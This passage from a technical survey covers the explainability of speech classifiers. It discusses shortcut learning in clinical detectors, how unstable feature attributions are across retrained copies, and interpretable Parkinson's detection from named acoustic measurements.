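Cleaning the audio can't remove every shortcut. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues trained text models on transcripts of clinical interviews about depression, using either the participant's answers or the interviewer's questions (*When Consistency Becomes Bias*, 2026). On an Italian dataset, one model got an F1 score of 0.79 from the answers and 0.98 from the questions.

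In the English interviews, the models focused on questions such as "Do you still go to therapy?" and "Do you feel therapy is useful?" Each question depends on the previous answer, so a model can use the sequence of questions to infer something about the participant without analysing anything the participant says.

The advantage of using the interviewer's questions was less consistent on test data that Watawana and colleagues had not used to choose their models. On one English dataset, the same type of model scored 0.56 from the questions and 0.40 from the answers, but on another it scored 0.53 from the questions and 0.68 from the answers. A speech model that is given recordings of both sides of an interview could also learn to rely on the questions, even if the recordings have no background noise.

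### The problem of unfamiliar audio

The main weakness of input corruption is that altered recordings differ from the training data. A model may fail on them because the information it relied on is gone, or because the sound is unfamiliar. Successes are therefore more informative than failures. If an emotion model can predict valence from a synthetic voice, the words must be contributing, but if its arousal score drops sharply, the synthetic voice itself could be part of the reason.

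Strong alterations can greatly lower a model's scores by themselves. Wagner and colleagues added background sounds to real speech, which shouldn't change a listener's judgement of the emotion. Quiet sounds lowered their best model's scores by less than 0.05, but sounds as loud as the speech lowered them by up to 0.278.

As a control, Corrêa and colleagues asked 40 people to identify the tone in their synthetic speech. Accuracy ranged from 39.4% to 62.0% depending on the synthesiser, compared with 70.8% for real recordings. An emotion recogniser that they had trained on real speech identified the tone 46–53% of the time. The tone was therefore detectable, which makes the synthesisers a less likely explanation for the language models' failure, although even people struggled with recordings from the worst synthesiser.

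A similar control for the arousal result would have a synthesiser read the podcast transcripts in excited and calm voices. If the model's arousal predictions changed with the voice, the neutral voice would be the reason for the earlier collapse. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues suggest controlling the emotion in the synthetic voice as future work.

Another option is to retrain the model on altered data. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a method called ROAR, which does this to separate the loss of important information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. If the retrained model also fails, the information is probably gone. But the retrained model is a different model, so its success doesn't show what the original relied on. The silence experiments have the same limitation.

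The same paper cites evidence that the pattern of deletions can reveal the answer. In speech, for example, the number of cuts could reveal how often a patient paused. Both problems also affect the methods in the next section, which mask parts of one recording to score each part's importance.

Developers can avoid some of the trouble by including altered examples in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) recommends this for text models and found that it made them much less sensitive to missing words. Replacing a deleted word's vector with zeros gave accuracies up to 10.45 percentage points lower than using the special mask symbol from the model's pretraining. Speech researchers face a similar choice when they replace deleted audio with digital silence, steady noise or a stretch of the original background.

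Researchers can also look for shortcuts without altering the audio. *XPPG-PCA* (2025), a paper on measuring the severity of speech disorders, tests whether noise level, recording length or speech rate alone can predict severity. If one of them can, a more complex model might be using it too.

Someone who knows both the illness and the recording conditions has to decide which cues a detector should be allowed to use, because this check doesn't settle whether a cue is legitimate. Speech rate, for example, falls as many disorders get worse, so it is a real symptom. Even an estimate of the noise level can reflect the disorder, because disordered speech distributes its energy differently.

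### Accurate for an indefensible reason

A dementia detector with 97.2% accuracy on the Pitt corpus may still be relying on background noise. If a clinic used it to test a man, it might flag him because a nearby ventilation fan sounded like the noise in the patients' recordings. That would be indefensible even if he did have dementia, because the fan has nothing to do with his health. He would also find the result hard to challenge, since his doctor would see only a high score from a detector with an excellent record.

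A standard accuracy test can't reveal that a detector relies on a shortcut if the test recordings contain the same shortcut as the training recordings. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021) notes that results depend on the test set and may not carry over to real use, and it recommends testing on many different datasets. For a dementia detector, the datasets should come from clinics that recorded patients and healthy people under the same conditions. Dementia researchers have begun to take the risk into account. *Dual Task Vector Merging* (2026), for example, cites shortcuts such as silence and recording artefacts as evidence that small clinical benchmarks are fragile.

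The emotion models raise a different ethical problem, because what someone says is a reasonable clue to how she feels. But it would be wrong to tell her that the system had judged her tone if it had judged her words. For example, a call centre might mark an employee down for sounding negative when her score came from the words in her script. If the score was low because she often had to say "not", the decision would be unfair even if it were explained honestly.

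Input corruption can help with individual cases like hers. The employer could have a neutral synthetic voice read her words and compare the new valence score with the original. If the score stayed low, the words were probably enough to produce it. But the synthetic voice might lower everyone's scores, so the employer would first have to measure its effect on other employees' scores.

A simple way to check a dementia detector is to run it on the interviewer's voice. If it gives the interviewer the same high score as the patient, the doctor has good reason not to trust the result.

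## Nine copies of one classifier and their conflicting explanations

Feature attribution explains a single decision by scoring how much each part of the recording contributed to the output. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen et al., 2025) examines whether these scores stay the same when developers train the same classifier again. The researchers fine-tuned nine copies of wav2vec 2.0 that gave almost identical answers, but the explanations often highlighted different parts of the same recording. The explanations agreed well only when the researchers silenced whole words in a task that depends on words.

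### Nearly identical classifiers

The copies had to recognise a speaker's gender, a speaker's identity or the intent behind a spoken command. For gender and identity, Shen and colleagues used 12,040 recordings of 40 people from Common Voice, a public collection. For intent, they used Fluent Speech Commands, a set of recordings of people talking to a voice assistant. The classifier has to name the action, object and location in each command, which for "Turn up the bedroom heat" are "increase", "heat" and "bedroom".

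They repeated the fine-tuning for each task with nine random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a training program's random choices, such as the order of the examples. All nine copies started from the same pretrained weights and kept the same convolutional encoder.

Accuracy was 99.9% for gender, 99.0% for identity and 99.8% for intent. But on recordings that at least one copy got wrong, the nine copies' agreement on gender was only 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. There were few such recordings, though, and this figure excludes every recording that all nine got right.

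### Four ways to score a recording

Saliency measures how much the output would change if one input value changed very slightly (the derivative of the output with respect to that value). It can miss important sounds when the model's confidence is already very high. Suppose the score for "female" rises from 0 to 1 as a vowel goes from silence to half its actual loudness, and then stays at 1. At full loudness, a slight change in the vowel doesn't change the score, so its saliency is zero.

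Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the derivatives along a path from silence to the real recording:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the recording, x′ is silence, f is the output, and α runs from 0 to 1. For a waveform, increasing α gradually turns up the volume. In the example, the vowel now gets the full score of 1.

Feature ablation is simpler. It replaces one piece of the recording with silence, runs the classifier again and records how far the output falls.

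LIME silences several randomly chosen pieces at once and repeats this many times. It then fits a simple model to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d

Each z is 1 if the piece is kept and 0 if it is silenced, and the weights w₁ to w_d are the scores. LIME fits the weights so that g matches the classifier's outputs as closely as possible, with versions that resemble the original recording counting more.

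For LIME and feature ablation on raw audio, Shen and colleagues split the recordings into 10-millisecond pieces, because shorter ones would have taken too much computing. A three-second recording therefore has 300 pieces.

### Comparing the top 20%

To compare two copies, Shen and colleagues took the highest-scoring 20% of each explanation and counted the overlap. They call this inter-seed agreement:

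ISA = (1/N) Σₙ |top(Aᵢ)ₙ ∩ top(Aⱼ)ₙ| / |top(Aᵢ)ₙ|

Aᵢ and Aⱼ are the scores from copies i and j, and the sum runs over all N test recordings. The sentence "I'll call you back tomorrow" has 149 frames, so the top 20% is about 30 frames. If one copy's explanation highlights frames 40 to 69 and another's highlights frames 55 to 84, they share 15 frames and the agreement is 0.5. Two random selections would share about six frames, for an agreement of 0.2. Nine copies make 36 pairs, and the researchers report the median agreement.

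At the finest resolution, agreement was below 0.6 for most combinations of method, task and input. Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its agreement was below 0.5 on most tasks. Its highest agreement was about 0.7, for gender, when it scored the encoder's output rather than the raw audio, and even then agreement varied widely between pairs. LIME's agreement was barely higher than a random shuffle's, probably because it had to estimate hundreds of weights and silencing 10 milliseconds hardly changes the classifier's output.

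Some of this disagreement could be trivial, because explanations that highlight neighbouring frames of the same vowel count as different. Shen and colleagues therefore also averaged the scores over whole words, which should have smoothed out such shifts, but agreement for intent still never exceeded 0.6.

Silencing each word as a unit sharply increased agreement on intent, although less for the location than for the action and the object. No method was consistently reliable for gender or identity at any resolution.

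### Silencing one word at a time

Shen and colleagues took the idea of word-level masking from Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*. The method finds where each word starts and ends, sets that stretch to zero and measures the change:

r(xᵢ) = f(k | x) − f(k | x without xᵢ)

Here f(k | x) is the probability the classifier gives to answer k. A positive score means the word supported the answer, and a negative score means the word counted against it.

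To score properties of the voice and the room, Pastor and colleagues instead changed the whole recording, for example by raising the pitch in several steps, and averaged the resulting drops in probability. The table shows both kinds of score for a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model that classified "Turn up the bedroom heat" correctly.

| Change to the recording | "Increase" | "Heat" | "Bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
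| Silence "Turn" | 0.250 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Silence "up" | 0.545 | 0 | 0.006 |
| Silence "the" | 0.260 | 0 | 0.087 |
| Silence "bedroom" | 0.139 | 0.014 | 0.997 |
| Silence "heat" | 0.021 | 0.550 | 0.323 |
| Speed up | 0.19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Slow down | 0.04 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Lower the pitch | 0.04 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Raise the pitch | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
| Add echo | 0.56 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Add noise | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

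Most of the word scores make sense. Silencing "bedroom" cut the probability of that location from nearly 1 to nearly 0. But "the" mattered slightly more than "Turn" for the action "increase", which is hard to explain by meaning. Perhaps the end of "up" runs into "the", or a gap at that point disrupts the model.

The scores for pitch and noise are less trustworthy because they depend on how strongly the researchers changed the recording. A 2023 preprint by Pastor and colleagues gave the same word scores for this command as the published version, but different pitch and noise scores, presumably because the researchers tried different amounts of pitch change and noise. In the preprint, raising the pitch had no effect on "bedroom", and the noise score for "heat" was 0.86. In the published version, those scores are 0.33 and 0.29. The published paper also gives results for each step, which show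 that only shifts of three semitones or more changed the prediction. "The model is robust to small changes in pitch" would be a better explanation than any single number.

Silencing one word at a time also fails when two words carry the same information. If someone says "Louder, turn it up", either half may be enough for the classifier to predict "increase". Silencing only one half would then change nothing, so both could score near zero. LIME can detect this because it also silences words together.

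To check the scores, Pastor and colleagues silenced the highest-scoring words step by step and averaged the drop in probability. For actions, the drop was 0.623 with single-word masking and 0.638 with LIME, compared with 0.299 for random scores. For emotion, it was 0.507 and 0.484, compared with 0.274. The explanations are clearly better than random, but the test favours the method because both work by silencing words. Pastor and colleagues acknowledge this connection.

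The method discards everything between the words, on the assumption that pauses don't affect the classification. That is mostly fine for voice commands, but it would be a serious flaw for explaining a dementia detector trained on the Pitt recordings, where the diagnosis can be predicted from the silence alone. Word-level masking would spread the scores over the patient's words and could never show that the background noise mattered.

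Fucci and colleagues recommend scoring the smallest units first, and they object more broadly that starting from words may fit the explanation to human expectations. But Shen and colleagues did roughly this when they averaged fine-grained scores over words, and the results weren't consistent. On the other hand, silencing whole words leaves little room for disagreement. The top 20% of a five-word command is a single word, so two explanations either match completely or not at all.

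### Attribution in speech recognition

Explanations of phoneme recognition can be tested differently, because people know roughly where in the recording each phoneme occurs. Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used recordings of 630 people reading the same sentence, in which linguists had marked every phoneme. They used LIME to explain each phoneme in a recogniser's output. The marked segment was among the three highest-scoring ones 62% of the time. When they cut the audio into 70-millisecond pieces and silenced only pieces near the phoneme, this rose to 96%, compared with 12% for a random ranking.

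The scoring behind the 96% is somewhat generous. A marked segment often overlaps two of the equal pieces, and Wu and colleagues counted either one as a hit. Leaving distant pieces alone also rules out many wrong answers in advance. The test also compares the explanation with the linguists' judgement rather than with what the recogniser did. If the recogniser had guessed a mumbled sound from its neighbours, a faithful explanation would highlight the neighbours and be marked wrong.

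Basic LIME also did worse for women, placing the marked segment in its top three 54% of the time, compared with 62% for men. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the recogniser's training data, in which 70% of the speakers were men. Explanations may therefore be least accurate for the groups on which a model performs worst.

Some researchers use a model's attention weights as an explanation that takes little extra computation. In many speech-to-text models, one part of the network encodes the audio and another writes the text, and cross-attention weights determine how much each encoded frame contributes to the next word. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared these weights with maps made by altering each recording 20,000 times. For the smallest model tested, computing the maps took about 27 hours. Transcribing the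 test set, which also produces the attention weights, took two and a half minutes.

With the attention weights averaged over all layers, their correlation with the maps was between 0.49 and 0.63, which Papi and colleagues describe as accounting for about half of the input's relevance. That may be an overestimate, because the share of variation two measures have in common is the square of their correlation, here 24–40%. Their deletion test also favored the maps. They removed the highest-scoring parts of the input step by step and measured how quickly the transcripts got worse. The attention weights scored 41.2 out of 100 and the full maps 91.3. When they reduced the maps to one score per moment, like the attention weights, the maps still scored 52.9. These models learned from transcripts, so the numbers may not apply to HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0.

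### Noisy scores or different cues

The nine copies' explanations may conflict because the scores are unreliable measurements of classifiers that work in much the same way. Alternatively, the classifiers may rely on different cues and be equally accurate because speech is so redundant. Pitch and resonances indicate the speaker's gender in nearly every vowel, so one copy could use the start of a sentence and another the end.

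Shen and colleagues start from the first reading, assuming that copies with the same pretrained weights and near-perfect accuracy use comparable features, so a reliable method should highlight the same parts. In their discussion, they suspect that the effects of such small pieces are tiny and noisy, but also that gender and speaker classifiers may use redundant cues spread over the whole recording.

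The strongest case for the second reading comes from medical images. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) retrained a chest X-ray classifier with different seeds and trained a second classifier to tell from an explanation which copy it came from. They scored consistency from 0, when the second classifier always succeeds, to 1, when it cannot tell the copies apart. The X-ray copies scored 0.33. On images of handwritten digits, the neural networks scored no more than 0.22, while support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training involves much less chance, scored 0.94.

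Watson and colleagues attribute the conflicting explanations to the networks learning different features, not to the explanation methods. In support, they show that the middle layers of two copies of a digit classifier had little in common, although the final layers were similar. But their measure is very sensitive, because a second classifier could distinguish two copies by a faint, systematic difference that no doctor would notice. Their argument also depends on the explanations being faithful, which is part of what is in dispute.

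Some evidence from speech also suggests that seeds matter. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted speech language models with several seeds and found that the copy that made the fewest word errors on familiar data made the most on Common Voice. Copies that look the same in one test can therefore have learned different things.

Running the same method twice on the same copy would reveal part of the answer. LIME chooses its pieces at random, so it can disagree with itself. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives the limit that such noise imposes when agreement is a correlation:

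highest possible agreement = √(r_A · r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the correlations between repeated measurements of each model. If they are 0.80 and 0.90, the two models' agreement can't exceed 0.85, even if they work identically. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) made this kind of comparison for language models and found that noise between runs explained almost none of the disagreement.

Saliency, integrated gradients and feature ablation make no random choices, so they give the same scores every time for the same copy. If a method's scores differ between copies, the copies themselves must differ. That difference may not matter, though. If all 149 frames are about equally useful for recognising a speaker's gender, tiny variations determine which 30 score highest.

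A better test would exchange the explanations between the copies. Suppose one copy's explanation highlights the first word and another's highlights the last. Researchers could run both copies on audio that keeps only the first word, then on audio that keeps only the last. If each copy succeeds only with the word from its own explanation, they rely on different cues. If both succeed with either word, the cues are redundant and the ranking is arbitrary. If both need the first word, the second explanation is wrong. Such heavily edited audio is unfamiliar to the models, so researchers would have to try several kinds of replacement for the removed audio. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, found that the choice of replacement can change which explanation method looks most faithful.

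The existing results suggest that the explanations conflict for different reasons in different tasks. For intent, silencing whole words showed that the copies largely depend on the same words, but integrated gradients gave those copies conflicting word scores, so the method probably causes the conflict. For gender and identity, redundant cues are a more plausible cause. Most signs of illness or emotion are also spread over a whole recording, so explanations of those judgements are likely to be at least as unstable, although Shen and colleagues didn't test them.

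### Consistent explanations can still be wrong

Shen and colleagues distinguish reliability (whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated) from validity (whether it measures the right thing). For feature attribution, validity is largely the same as faithfulness. They tested only reliability, which they argue has to come first.

A reliable method can be completely unfaithful. Suppose a program always highlights the loudest 20% of a recording. Its agreement would be 1.0 across all nine copies and any other classifiers, because it never uses the classifier. Word-level masking does run the classifier, but its consistency alone doesn't show that its scores are right.

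Conversely, a faithful method can score low on inter-seed agreement if the copies rely on different cues, because its explanations must then differ too. Low agreement is a good reason to distrust an explanation until someone has tested it, but it doesn't prove the explanation wrong.

Other studies measure reliability by changing the recording instead of the model. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, added mild noise or small time shifts to recordings and compared the explanations of Whisper's output before and after. On a scale from 0 to 1, LIME scored 0.60 for stability, integrated gradients 0.63 and their own attention-based method 0.78. They measured faithfulness separately and describe all their measures as proxies that can't prove an explanation complete.

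Averages over many recordings seem more stable than single explanations. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that attributions for images can vary between seeds, but finds that its summaries of whole datasets stay much the same. *Exploring Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Speech Emotion Recognition with Distribution-Shift* (Hjuler, Clemmensen and Das, 2025) uses LIME to score frequency bands instead of moments in time. It compares a classifier built on wav2vec 2.0 with one built on conventional acoustic measurements, and the scores did not differ significantly in 8 of 12 comparisons. With only ten recordings per emotion, however, the test could easily have missed real differences. Developers can use averages like these to look for shortcuts, but the averages don't explain why a classifier flagged a particular person.

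### One explanation out of nine

Suppose a clinic's classifier flags the woman who said "I'll call you back tomorrow", and her doctor shows her a heat map that highlights the pause before "tomorrow". The other eight copies would also have flagged her, but some of their heat maps would have highlighted her vowels. If the scores are noise, the heat map is no evidence that the pause mattered, and the clinic shouldn't show it to her.

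If the copies rely on different cues, the heat map may be correct for the copy that classified her, and the other eight are irrelevant to what caused her result. She would still have a reason to complain, because chance during training determined which cue counted against her. After a routine update, the clinic could give her the same result for a different reason.

A misleading explanation can do more harm than no explanation. A doctor who sees only a score knows that she has no reason for it and may order another test. If a heat map highlights a pause, she can listen to the recording, hear the pause and take it as confirmation, even though nearly everyone pauses. Pastor and colleagues asked 35 people with some knowledge of machine learning to rate how plausible the team's word-level explanations were, and those for the English commands averaged 3.13 out of 4. Such ratings are useful for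 designing a display, but they don't measure whether an explanation is true, because the raters see only whether it matches what they expected.

A company could also abuse the choice between equally accurate copies by training nine and deploying the one whose explanations look most respectable. It might not even need to retrain. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) changed recordings inaudibly so that the heat maps of deepfake detectors were distorted while the predicted label stayed the same. Someone who wants to contest a decision therefore needs access to the model and the original recording, because a heat map is too easy to manipulate.

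Combining several models doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Watson and colleagues' X-ray experiment, three networks that voted on the answer had a consistency of 0.34, almost the same as a single network's. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) proposes averaging a model's weights during training. This made text models more stable with almost no loss in performance, but that doesn't show it would work for speech.

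In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) found similar conflicts in a classifier that separates news from opinion in French-language articles from a Belgian broadcaster's website. A simpler classifier based on named features of the text always gave the same explanation but was less accurate. The researchers recommend reporting how explanations vary across equally accurate models instead of showing only one explanation.

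The clinic could report that seven of the nine copies highlighted the woman's pause. That would be more honest than showing a single heat map, and her doctor would know if the copies were split. But only one copy produced her score, and if it was one of the other two, the majority's explanation is wrong for her.

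## Parkinson's detection from opaque and from named features

Explanations produced after training can differ even between copies of the same classifier, so some researchers build the explanation into the detector instead. Parkinson's disease is a good test of this approach. An estimated 70–90% of people with the disease develop voice or speech problems, such as hoarseness, flat pitch and slurred consonants, and phoneticians already know how to measure many of these.

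So far, detectors that use only such named measurements have been less accurate. In *Unveiling Interpretability in Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Parkinson's Diagnosis*, Gimeno-Gómez, Botelho and colleagues (2024) compared them with detectors using wav2vec 2.0 on five datasets and found a gap of 6 to 13 percentage points. Researchers have tried to close this gap by combining the two kinds of input, or by searching wav2vec-like representations for interpretable parts.

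### The accuracy cost of named measurements

Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues started with 655 measurements and kept 35 that clinicians can interpret. Four describe articulation (the average and spread of the first two formants), 14 describe the opening and closing of the vocal folds, seven describe the vibration of the folds (including jitter and shimmer), and ten describe prosody, such as pitch, loudness and pauses. Shortening the list hardly affected accuracy and sometimes improved it.

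The opaque detector used a large wav2vec 2.0 model trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. The model was kept frozen, and its vectors came from layer 7 of 24. In a preliminary comparison, this layer did slightly better than its neighbours and much better than the first and last layers.

The table shows the F1 scores in per cent, averaged over the speaking tasks in each dataset. The last column is for a detector that combines both inputs.

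| Dataset | Language | Named | Opaque | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVoz | Spanish (Spain) | 69.0 | 79.4 | 77.4 |
| PC-GITA | Spanish (Colombia) | 64.1 | 75.7 | 74.0 |
| FraLusoPark | Portuguese | 60.6 | 73.8 | 67.9 |
| GermanPD | German | 66.3 | 72.7 | 74.3 |
| CzechPD | Czech | 57.8 | 71.1 | 65.7 |

The gap between the named measurements and the opaque representations depends heavily on what people say. When people held a single vowel, the named measurements averaged 61.5% and the opaque representations 63.5%. For sentences, the named measurements scored 65.2% and the opaque representations 78.7%. The gap is probably wider for sentences because 21 of the 35 named measurements describe the vocal folds, which a held vowel shows well, while only four describe articulation.

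The gap was widest when the detector was tested on an unfamiliar dataset. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues trained it on monologues from four datasets and tested it on the fifth. With opaque features, it scored between 72.8% and 78.9%. With named features, it scored 65.4% on the German data but only 41.3% and 39.9% on the two Spanish datasets, which is worse than chance. Language can't be the main reason, since the detector tested on each Spanish dataset had been trained on the other.

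Favaro, Tsai and colleagues, in *Interpretable Speech Features vs. DNN Embeddings*, also found opaque features more accurate in a multilingual comparison, but they describe both opaque and named features as robust. The collapse may therefore come from these particular measurements or from how the detector scaled them. The detector expresses each measurement relative to the healthy speakers in the training data, and a different microphone could shift that baseline.

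The choice of opaque model matters too. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (Plantinga, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 32 people from Quebec who described a picture in French or English. Its F1 scores are medians over five runs, in per cent.

| Input | French | English | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| eGeMAPS (an extended version of GeMAPS) | 52.6 | 54.6 | 53.7 |
| Another set of voice measurements | 74.7 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
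| wav2vec 2.0 base | 78.7 | 56.4 | 68.8 |
| HuBERT base | 80.0 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| WavLM base+ | 84.2 | 70.6 | 76.5 |
| Whisper Small | 87.5 | 75.0 | 81.1 |

wav2vec 2.0 beat the better set of measurements by only 2.9 points overall and lost to it in English. WavLM beat it by 10.6. Each person makes up about 3% of this test set, so the smaller gaps could easily be chance.

None of these comparisons gives the price of a detector that is interpretable by design. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues fed their 35 measurements into a network with about 4.2 million weights, to match the size of the opaque one. A doctor can check the jitter that goes in but can't follow what happens to it afterwards. A neural additive model would let her do that:

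score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each measurement x has its own learned curve f, so the curve for jitter shows how many points it added. *RECA-PD* (Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) cites a Parkinson's detector of this kind and reports that it is substantially less accurate than other systems. The paper attributes this to the lack of interactions, which means the model can't learn that a long pause matters more when the speech around it is slow. However, a network with 4.2 million weights may be a poor way to use 35 numbers from about a hundred people, so a simpler classifier might do better than the first table suggests.

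### Cross-attention between measurements and frames

The combined detector in the first table uses attention, an operation that compares a set of vectors called queries with another set called keys. It turns the results into shares and uses them to mix a third set, the values:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The softmax makes the shares in each row add up to 1, and d is the length of each key vector. In cross-attention, the queries and keys come from different sources. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues took the queries and values from wav2vec 2.0 and used the 35 measurements as keys.

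For the woman's sentence "I'll call you back tomorrow", the queries are a table of 149 frames by 1,024 numbers, while each of the 35 measurements is a single number for the whole recording. One branch of the detector copies each measurement 1,024 times so that the two tables can be multiplied. This gives a score for each measurement at each frame, which is meant to show when that measurement mattered. Another branch copies each measurement 149 times and gets a score for each measurement in each of the 1,024 dimensions instead. The detector turns both sets of scores into shares, uses them to mix the values, and averages each result down to 35 numbers. It then classifies the recording from all 70.

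The copying has a consequence that Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues don't discuss. Because all the copies are identical, the score for frame t and measurement f reduces to a product:

score(t, f) = s(t) · k(f)

Here k(f) is the woman's value for the measurement, relative to healthy speakers, and s(t) is the sum of the numbers in the frame's query, divided by a constant. Suppose her jitter is 2, her pause length 0 and her pitch variation −1. The softmax gives jitter 84% of the attention in a frame where s(t) is 1, and gives pitch variation 71% in a frame where s(t) is −1. Her highest measurement gets the most attention when s(t) is positive, and her lowest does when s(t) is negative.

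A heat map made from these shares can't show that the detector found jitter in a particular vowel. Gimeno-Gómez and colleagues interpret one patient's map as linking vowels to vocal-fold vibration and consonants partly to articulation. But in their equations, such a change over time can only come from s(t), which isn't specific to any one measurement.

Their other evidence is mixed. In sentences designed to test emphasis, prosody received more attention when speakers had to stress certain words (a median of 15.7 against 5.3), but the ranges overlapped widely. The patterns also differed between datasets. For these analyses, the researchers used the model from their best training run and only the recordings it classified correctly. They argue that the explanations help clinicians even when the detector is wrong, but they examined no wrong predictions. They do warn that high attention to pauses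 doesn't mean the patient pauses more, and that no clinicians have validated the explanations.

Plantinga and colleagues object that adding interpretable features doesn't explain what the deep-learning part of the network does. The values being mixed still come from wav2vec 2.0, so these features only influence the proportions in which the values are mixed.

### Making the measurements the source of the decision

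Zhong and colleagues found that the original detector computed its shares across the 35 measurements but then mixed the values across frames, where the shares no longer added up to 1. As a result, longer recordings produced larger outputs, and explanation scores weren't comparable between patients. Correcting this error also made the detector more accurate.

Their own design, RECA-PD, reverses the roles. It sorts the same 35 measurements into articulation, vocal-fold opening and closing, vocal-fold vibration, and prosody. A small network turns each group into a vector of 1,024 numbers without seeing the other groups. These four vectors serve as both keys and values, and wav2vec 2.0 supplies only the queries. For each frame, attention divides 100% between the four groups. After averaging over the frames, the decision depends on:

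z = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + a₄v₄, where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ = 1

The vectors v come only from named measurements, and wav2vec 2.0 can affect the result only through the four weights a. For the woman's sentence, this reduces 152,576 opaque numbers to four.

Zhong and colleagues compared four versions on PC-GITA, using syllable repetition, sentences and monologues combined. Sensitivity is the percentage of patients a detector correctly identifies as having Parkinson's, and specificity is the percentage of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy.

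| Detector | F1 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cross-attention | 77.5 | 76.5 | 79.2 |
| Corrected cross-attention | 79.2 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Corrected, with raw measurements as values | 75.9 | 75.6 | 76.4 |
| RECA-PD | 77.3 | 75.6 | 80.2 |

With separate training for each task, RECA-PD scored nearly as high as the corrected detector on sentences (78.0% against 79.6%) but much lower on monologues (66.5% against 77.2%). Each person recorded only one long monologue. Cutting each monologue into ten clips raised RECA-PD's score to 73.8%, so the shortage of training examples explains much of the difference.

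RECA-PD is an improvement, but its decisions can still depend on opaque weights. Suppose the articulation vector pushes the score towards Parkinson's and the prosody vector pushes it towards healthy. wav2vec 2.0 could then determine the result by giving one vector more weight. Two patients with identical measurements could get opposite results, with "articulation" as the explanation for one and "prosody" for the other. Zhong and colleagues could test this by fixing all four weights at 25% and measuring how much accuracy falls. If it fell to the level of named measurements alone, much of the decision would depend on wav2vec 2.0's weighting.

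The explanation is also coarse. A doctor who reads "articulation 60%" doesn't know which of the four formant measurements mattered, or whether they counted for or against the disease. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the weights don't show severity and that neurologists or patients may not be familiar with the categories.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder leaves the detector as it is and tries to rewrite its vectors in a more readable form. It is a separate network that turns a vector into a list of features, most of them at or near zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. The hope is that each feature will respond to only one thing. Plantinga and colleagues used this version:

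m = sigmoid(W_m x + b_m)

f = (W_e x + b_e) · m

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is the original vector, f the list of features and x̂ the reconstruction. The mask m contains a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, which switches it off or on (the formula leaves out a scaling factor that changes early in training). The multiplication in the second line is feature by feature. Training minimises:

loss = (1/N) Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² + λ · (1/K) Σ mⱼ ‖W_d,ⱼ‖

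The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction of the N numbers in x, and the right-hand term penalises switching on many of the K features. The right-hand term multiplies each mask value by the size of that feature's decoder weights, because otherwise the network could keep the mask values near zero and compensate with huge weights. The researchers set λ to 0.001 and K to only 64, since they had little data.

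They applied this to a detector trained on recordings from the Quebec Parkinson Network, which cover 208 patients and 52 healthy speakers. All the recordings were made in a quiet room with the same kind of headset microphone, which reduces the risk of the background-noise shortcut found in dementia data. The detector combines all the frames of a recording into one vector, weighting some frames more than others, and the autoencoder rewrites that vector as 64 features. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction from these features lowered the F1 score by less than two points, so the features retain nearly everything the detector needs.

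To name the features, Plantinga and colleagues compared them with 33 known properties of the recordings and speakers. The strongest match was between feature 61 and spectral flux, which measures how much the sound's spectrum changes from one moment to the next:

flux = (1/T) Σₜ (Aₜ/F) Σ_f (Sₜ₊₁,f − Sₜ,f)²

S is the energy at time t and frequency f, T and F are the numbers of time steps and frequencies, and A is the weight the detector gives to time t. The correlation was 0.85. Feature 26 matched spectral flatness, a measure of how noise-like a sound is, with a correlation of 0.82. Low flux and high flatness were associated with a prediction of Parkinson's, which fits the weaker articulation and breathier voices of many patients. Another feature tracked whether the person spoke French or English, but it was only weakly related to the prediction. No feature strongly matched age, sex or pauses.

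The researchers also had brain scans from around the time of the recordings. Both spectral flux and feature 61 correlated with the size of the putamen, a region involved in motor control that can shrink early in the disease. Neither correlated significantly with the three neighbouring regions tested. This makes it more plausible that the detector picks up something about the disease. But the researchers don't mention adjusting for age, sex or head size, all of which affect brain volumes, and a correlation across a group can't confirm an individual patient's result.

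The pretrained model in this study was Whisper Small, which isn't self-supervised. Plantinga and colleagues chose it because it was nearly as accurate as the best model they tried and needed less computation to run.

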